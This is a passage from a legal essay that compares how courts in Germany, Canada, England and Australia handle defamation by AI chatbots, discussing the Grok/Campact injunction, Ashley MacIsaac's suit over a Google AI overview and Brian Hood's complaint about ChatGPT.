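The Hamburg case arose on August 6, 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state money. The list included Campact, a political campaigning association, with the remark that a high share of its funds came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly.

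LG Hamburg (2025) issued an injunction on September 23, without a hearing. The published order does not name the defendant, but heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies it as xAI. The judges held that the company adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on the account it ran. They reasoned that users would not take the statements less seriously just because a machine wrote them, since Grok described its answers as based on facts. The company had to show that the claim was true, but it submitted nothing on the point. It is unclear whether the order became final.

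Campact won in seven weeks. In an American court, Campact would probably be a public figure, at least on the subject of its funding, because it campaigns on political issues, and it would have needed evidence about what somebody at xAI believed. Its claim might have failed before that point, because an American judge could doubt that being said to take public money damages a reputation. The Hamburg judges thought that it did in this context, so xAI lost partly because German law has a broader idea of harm, and not only because it has a different rule of fault.

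### Canada and England

Canada comes closer to strict liability for damages. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) explain in *When AI Speaks for Itself* that a plaintiff there must prove that the words were defamatory, referred to him and reached at least one other person, but need not prove carelessness or intent. They think a court might find that somebody who gave an agent its role and objectives, or failed to install safeguards, helped publish its statements. That would put MJ Rathbun's operator at serious risk of liability. Canada's Supreme Court considered the American actual malice rule in 1995 and declined to adopt it.

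Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Nova Scotia fiddler, would almost certainly be a public figure in the United States. In December 2025 he learned that a Google AI overview described him as a sex offender, after a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologised, rdnewsnow reports. MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in Ontario in February 2026, alleging that the overview falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child over the internet.

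Unlike Walters, MacIsaac had an identifiable reader who believed the accusation and acted on it. Starbuck is still trying to prove that he had one. MacIsaac's lawyers nevertheless pleaded more than Canadian libel law requires. According to CKOM, they alleged that the overview had a "defective design" and that Google "knew, or ought to have known" it could return untrue information. "Ought to have known" describes negligence, which would not be enough for a celebrity suing in an American court. No judge ruled on any of this, because MacIsaac ended the suit on July 29 (Powless, 2026, in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

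Defences bring back some concern with the publisher's state of mind. Since 2009, Canadian publishers have been able to defend a false report on a matter of public interest by showing that they tried diligently to verify it. A chatbot that only generates text verifies nothing, but a developer whose system checked each accusation against a reliable source might have an argument. The defence therefore rewards the precaution that Brown's approach would require.

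Peter Wills, who has compared English and Canadian libel law as they apply to language models, warns that small differences between old decisions may have large consequences when a program writes the text. For example, the defence of honest opinion fails in England if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and nobody at a developer holds the opinions its chatbot writes. In Canada it is enough that somebody could honestly have held the opinion, so the same chatbot statement might be defensible there but not in England. England also requires serious harm to reputation, which would defeat many claims over answers that reached only one sceptical reader.

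### Brian Hood's correction

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal in the 2000s, found in 2023 that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery. His lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first step in an Australian defamation claim. According to The Federalist Society's *When AI Defames*, he dropped the matter in February 2024, after OpenAI had corrected ChatGPT, and cited the expense of litigation. The author's law firm represents Starbuck, which may have influenced the author's views on American law, but nothing suggests that the account of Hood is wrong.

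Hood got roughly what Lidsky's rule would have given him, a correction without compensation. Australian law would not have required him to prove that OpenAI knew anything, which may be why the company acted. But he gave up a claim for damages that an American mayor could hardly have brought. Even when the rule of fault favors a plaintiff, the cost of a lawsuit can stop the case.

### What the German orders may have suppressed

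The plaintiffs in Munich and Hamburg did much better than Wolf River, which sued in March 2025 and is still waiting for a ruling on the merits. They won quickly and did not need any internal emails. It is harder to tell what harm their victories did to everyone else.

The Munich case gives one reason for concern. Google had submitted customers' complaints about the publisher to the court, including some about subscriptions that people had paid for and not received. Some of those customers may have been right. The judges still banned statements that the publisher kept demanding money after payment and did not unlock digital content, because Google could not prove them true. Alabama law also required the Times to prove truth in 1960, and the U.S. Supreme Court later removed that burden in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* for reports on matters of public concern.

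The same case also contains some contrary evidence. After the complaint, Google's system continued to discuss the shop, and its overview distinguished the publisher from the company with the bad reputation. That is more useful to a customer than either the accusation or silence. One example can't establish how often this happens. Researchers could estimate it better by running the same questions about criticised businesses in Germany and the United States over several months, and recording how often the overview disappears or leaves out a documented complaint.

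Lawsuits can't supply that information, because people sue only over answers that a chatbot gave. If a developer stops its chatbot from mentioning a minister's real conviction, the minister has no reason to sue, and the user who asked about it will probably never know.
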